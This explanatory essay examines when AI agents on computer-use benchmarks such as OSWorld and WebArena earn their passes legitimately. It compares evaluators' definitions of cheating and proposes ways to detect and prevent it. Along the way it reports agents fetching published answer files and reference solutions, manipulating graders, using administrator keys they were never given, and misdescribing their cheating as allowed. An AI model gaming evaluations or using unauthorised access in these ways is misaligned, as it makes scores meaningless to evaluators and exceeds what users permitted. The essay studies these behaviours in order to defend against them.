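A benchmark's rules can also forbid a route, as OSWorld-Verified does when it adds "using only built-in features" to an instruction. An agent that reads this and installs an extension anyway has broken the rule. If the rule appears only in the paper or the grader's code, which the agent wasn't shown, the agent isn't to blame for breaking it, but its pass may still be worthless as a measurement.

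Finally, the user can forbid a route that the benchmark or the site allows. Someone might tell an agent to make a bank transfer through the website, not the API, because they want to read the confirmation page first. If the agent uses the API, it has disobeyed the user even if the right amount reaches the right account. On a benchmark, the user's request and the designers' rules usually arrive in the same prompt, so the distinction between them is easy to overlook.

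Breaking a stated rule or a user's instruction is clearly a violation. Evaluators' definitions of cheating differ on routes that neither the rules nor the user mentioned.

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST), define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the designers implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". In the longer account that accompanies their post, NIST adds that this depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the prompt stated a rule or what the model understood. By this standard, an agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script is cheating if the benchmark is meant to test GUI skill, but not if it is meant to test office work.

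The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses "cheating" for shortcuts that are outside a task's scope or that the rules explicitly disallow. The term doesn't necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Under this definition, the spreadsheet script would probably not be cheating on OSWorld, because most of the benchmark's instructions don't limit the method.

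*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) calls a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was intended to test. It calls the pass a violation only if there is also evidence that the agent used a specific trick, that it chose the trick knowingly (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that the trick affected the grade or was meant to. This is the most useful approach for routes around the GUI, because an evaluator can discount a pass without accusing the agent of anything.

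Deciding whether a pass is legitimate still takes judgment. When two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passes, they disagreed on five, and the same person was stricter every time. It is also hard to establish an agent's intent by asking it. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models that had tried to cheat described what they did as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

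### Five routes and four questions

Four questions help to decide the cases that nobody mentioned:

- Would the designers accept the route if someone showed it to them?
- Did the user get everything they asked for, with the same side effects and checks as by the ordinary route?
- Did the agent use only access that the user has?
- Can readers still take the score as a measure of the skill it names?

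The table applies them to five routes, starting with the least objectionable.

| Route | Designers accept it | User's goal met in full | Only the user's access | Score keeps its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published API with the user's own key | Usually | Yes, if the site applies the same checks | Yes | Not as a score for GUI skill |
| Script that edits a spreadsheet | Probably, on OSWorld | Depends on what else the script changes | Yes | Not as a score for GUI skill |
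| Undocumented endpoint | Designers disagree | Uncertain | Yes, though the site's owner may object | Not as a score for GUI skill |
| Administrator key the user never gave the agent | No | Possibly | No | No |
| The benchmark's published answer file | No | Often | Yes | No |

Using the published API is the easiest case to defend, and some of WebArena's creators evidently accept it. A user who wants a count of commits gets the same number through the API as through the GUI.

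Graders can pass results that no designer would defend, so the fact that the spreadsheet script passes doesn't show that the designers would accept it. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The grader checks only that the zoom level has gone down from 260%, so an agent that uses the GUI to set it to an unreadable 10% passes. That agent has failed the user even though it only clicked, whereas an agent that correctly fills the blank cells with a script has done what the user wanted. Whether an agent clicked is therefore a poor guide to whether it gamed the task.

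Researchers disagree about whether agents should use undocumented endpoints. Song and colleagues prepared such endpoints for their agents, while OSWorld 2.0 counts calls to hidden APIs as unsafe.

 

An agent that calls an endpoint behind a web page with the user's own login stays within the user's account, but it may do something the page doesn't let the user do. Suppose a shop removes its "Cancel" button once an order has shipped, but the endpoint behind the button still accepts requests. If an agent uses the endpoint to cancel the order, a grader would see the cancelled order the user wanted. But a person using the page couldn't have cancelled it, and the shop's owner would call it a bug. A benchmark that allows these endpoints should therefore limit agents to operations that the page offers the user at that moment.

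Using an administrator key found in a configuration file is a clearer case, because the agent uses authority that nobody gave it, even if it completes the task perfectly. AISI lists attempts to gain extra privileges on systems outside the task among the common kinds of cheating it saw. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, tells its auditors to treat calls to the scoring service's internal administrative endpoints as cheating. When the evaluator supplies the key, as Song and colleagues did by giving their API-only agent an administrator's token, any doubt about it concerns the evaluator's set-up and not the agent's conduct.

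The answer file shows why no single question is enough. An agent that downloads the reference copy of a finished spreadsheet and saves it in the right place may give the user exactly the file they asked for, using only a public download, so the route is acceptable on two of the four questions. It is still illegitimate because it exists only for benchmark tasks. Nobody has published a finished copy of a real user's spreadsheet, so passing the task this way is no evidence that the agent could do the job for a real user. The same objection applies to endpoints that exist only for testing, but not to GitLab's API.

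### Whether agents have fetched the answers

Epoch AI warned that a model could find OSWorld's public dataset online and download the relevant part of the target state, often a single file, but knew of no case. There still appears to be no public report of an agent doing this in an ordinary run of OSWorld or WebArena. However, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited both benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and found that agents could access WebArena's answers and manipulate OSWorld's grader. They then fixed both flaws.

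Agents have fetched answers on other benchmarks:

- *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent working on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. It opened a public dataset entry, noting that the entry might contain the answer, and then gave the answer it found there.
- Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in a BrowseComp run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the model still got five right. The overall score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.
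- *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports an audit of 500 passes by an open model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The judge, another model, flagged 24 as reward hacking, including four in which the agent had downloaded the benchmark's own solution and tests. Counting the 24 as failures lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

The rate of violations varies widely between models and benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman attribute at least 0.1% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to models looking up newer versions of the code. On the related SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found violations on 73% of the matched tasks that Claude Fable 5 had passed, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these violations involved finding the reference solution in the project's version history. Test conditions differed between models, so the figures can't be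 used to rank the models' honesty, but they make it unsafe to assume that agents won't look up OSWorld's answers.

In these cases, an agent is gaming the benchmark even if the prompt doesn't forbid the route, because it can recognise a file of reference solutions without being given a rule. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts reference solutions in a folder with a notice marking it as off limits. In a version whose prompt gave no instruction about the folder, Kimi K3 found a solution, wrote "JACKPOT!" in its reasoning, and planned to use it as a source of correct output.

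To detect gaming on OSWorld or WebArena, evaluators would have to trace the source of the result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this by checking whether each value in an answer came from a command's output, something the agent read, or text the agent typed itself. It does not flag a value if the task permits a direct answer. On a web task, the evaluator would also need to check which address the value came from, because a commit count from GitLab and one from a leaked answer file could both appear as command output.

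*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) gives its judge a useful distinction between using the network to get a task's answer and using it to learn how to work the answer out. It also tells the judge that solving an easy task correctly is not a hack, so a three-line script should not be penalized for being short. But the distinction was written for terminal tasks and needs adjusting for the web. GitLab's list of contributors directly supplies the answer to a question about who made the most commits, but so does the page that a browsing agent reads. The test should be whether the answer came from the site in the task or from the benchmark's own materials.

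Prevention is easier on WebArena because testers host the sites and can block everything else. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* suggests doing this for closed environments. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet, so its testers would need a list of permitted sites. Blocking only the page that hosts the dataset might not be enough. In one repair, Luo and colleagues closed the route an agent had used, but the same information was still available by another route. To check past runs, researchers could search OSWorld-Verified's public action records.

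### How the three views would rule

People who would let agents take any route would accept the API call and the spreadsheet script, provided the user got everything they asked for. They would probably also accept an undocumented endpoint if it did only what the page allowed. They can consistently reject the administrator key and the answer file, because they argue that any permitted route should count, and an agent in real use would have neither the key nor the file.

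Those who want to require the GUI would give no credit in any of the five cases. But they have good reason to treat the first three as failures to follow the test's format rather than as cheating, and even then only if the instruction stated the format. If it didn't, the agent used a gap the designers left, and the designers can fix the instruction and rerun the test.

People who want developers to declare which interfaces their agents use would put the API call and the script in the hybrid ranking, along with an undocumented endpoint if the developer disclosed it. Labeling the other two would not make them legitimate. If a column showed that an agent had read the answers, readers could only ignore its score.

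All three views therefore reject the stolen key and the answer file, but they differ over routes that an honest agent might take. When a benchmark's rules don't cover those routes, comparisons are unfair because, as NIST points out about loopholes in general, models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions are at a disadvantage. For example, one agent may assume the terminal is off limits and click through 200 cells, while another writes a script and finishes in a minute.

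Designers can avoid most of this by listing the permitted routes in the prompt. CAISI's reviewers can add a separate "unintended solution" flag to a run's score, which is useful when an agent still finds a route the designers hadn't considered. An evaluator could keep the pass, attach the flag, and decide before the next edition whether to allow the route. Calling the route cheating would penalize the agent for breaking a rule that didn't exist when it did the work.
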